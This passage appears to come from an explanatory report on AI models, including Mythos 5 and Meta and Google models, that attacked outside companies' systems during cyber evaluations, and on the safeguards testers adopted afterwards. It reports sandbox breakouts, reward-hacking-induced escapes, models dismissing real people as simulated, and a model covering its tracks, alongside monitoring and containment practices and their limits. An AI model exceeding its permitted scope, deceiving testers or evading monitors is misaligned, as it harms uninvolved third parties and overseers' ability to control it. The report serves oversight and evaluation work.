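The UK incident also makes it harder to blame the false prompt for everything, because the institute neither cut off the internet nor pretended that it had, yet Mythos 5 still argued that real people were simulated. The model's conduct was also worse in one respect, since it covered its tracks in the UK test, while Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four cases. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic later judged that behaviour to be severe overreach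 and dishonesty.

AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. By that definition, the UK case was partly a failure of alignment, although the testers had left the limits unclear. Anthropic's incidents also had an operational cause. The company believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, however badly the models were inclined to behave.

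The source of the inclination is less clear. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. This suggests that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but doesn't show that it caused these incidents. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its real training runs, but this reasoning did not become more common during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause.

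Irregular helped with Anthropic's July review and began its own investigation. Anthropic has an interest in how people divide the blame between the two companies, but it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. One of Meta's models entered another company's systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August), and Google's Gemini models did the same to three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September).

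### What internet access adds to a test

A model tested offline may look less dangerous than it is, because real attackers can use the internet. But an open connection puts outsiders at risk without their agreement. In these tests, they included a software maintainer and a company that scans packages for malware. Internet access can also make the result less informative, because an agent that spends its run trying to get code into an unrelated project isn't showing how well it can attack the range.

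The institute originally allowed internet access for downloading tools, which does not require the whole internet. It now uses tighter network controls in its cyber ranges, as it already did in its other evaluations, and staff have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic allows no internet access by default. If an outside tester needs it, the company will first consider whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

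A full simulation avoids the danger altogether. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run in Petri, a tool that uses AI models to imitate everything the tested model can reach. This works well for studying what a model is inclined to attempt, but poorly for measuring hacking ability, because whether an attack works depends on what another model writes, not on a real computer. Astra was also frequently suspicious of its results, which makes them harder to rely on. Testers therefore still need real networks to measure ability.

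### New rules for testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own tests. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows.

Before each evaluation, testers should check that the only outside connection is to the model. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that the task can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is broken.

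Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. This seems right, because in the Irregular tests the claim of no access was false and gave the models a reason to dismiss real systems as simulated. An instruction still applies even if someone has misconfigured the network. The UK replays also support this advice, because the explicit prohibition reduced attacks far more than information about the target did, though it did not stop them all.

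Testers should also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the exercise if it goes out of scope. In its own environments, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its earlier incidents, but catching known behaviour is easier than catching something new, and the same caveat applies to OpenAI's improved monitors.

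Anthropic also promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. Such checks matter more than a vendor's written commitment, because Irregular did not know its machines were online and could have promised in good faith that they weren't. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for the organisations it allows to use Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards even outside tests.

The UK institute, AISI, paused its highest-risk cyber tests and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on its security. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations.

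Both organisations have also brought in METR. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it transcripts from outside the incident periods, as well as access to employees, who may share confidential information. This investigation is broader than the one OpenAI allowed. The UK institute is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.
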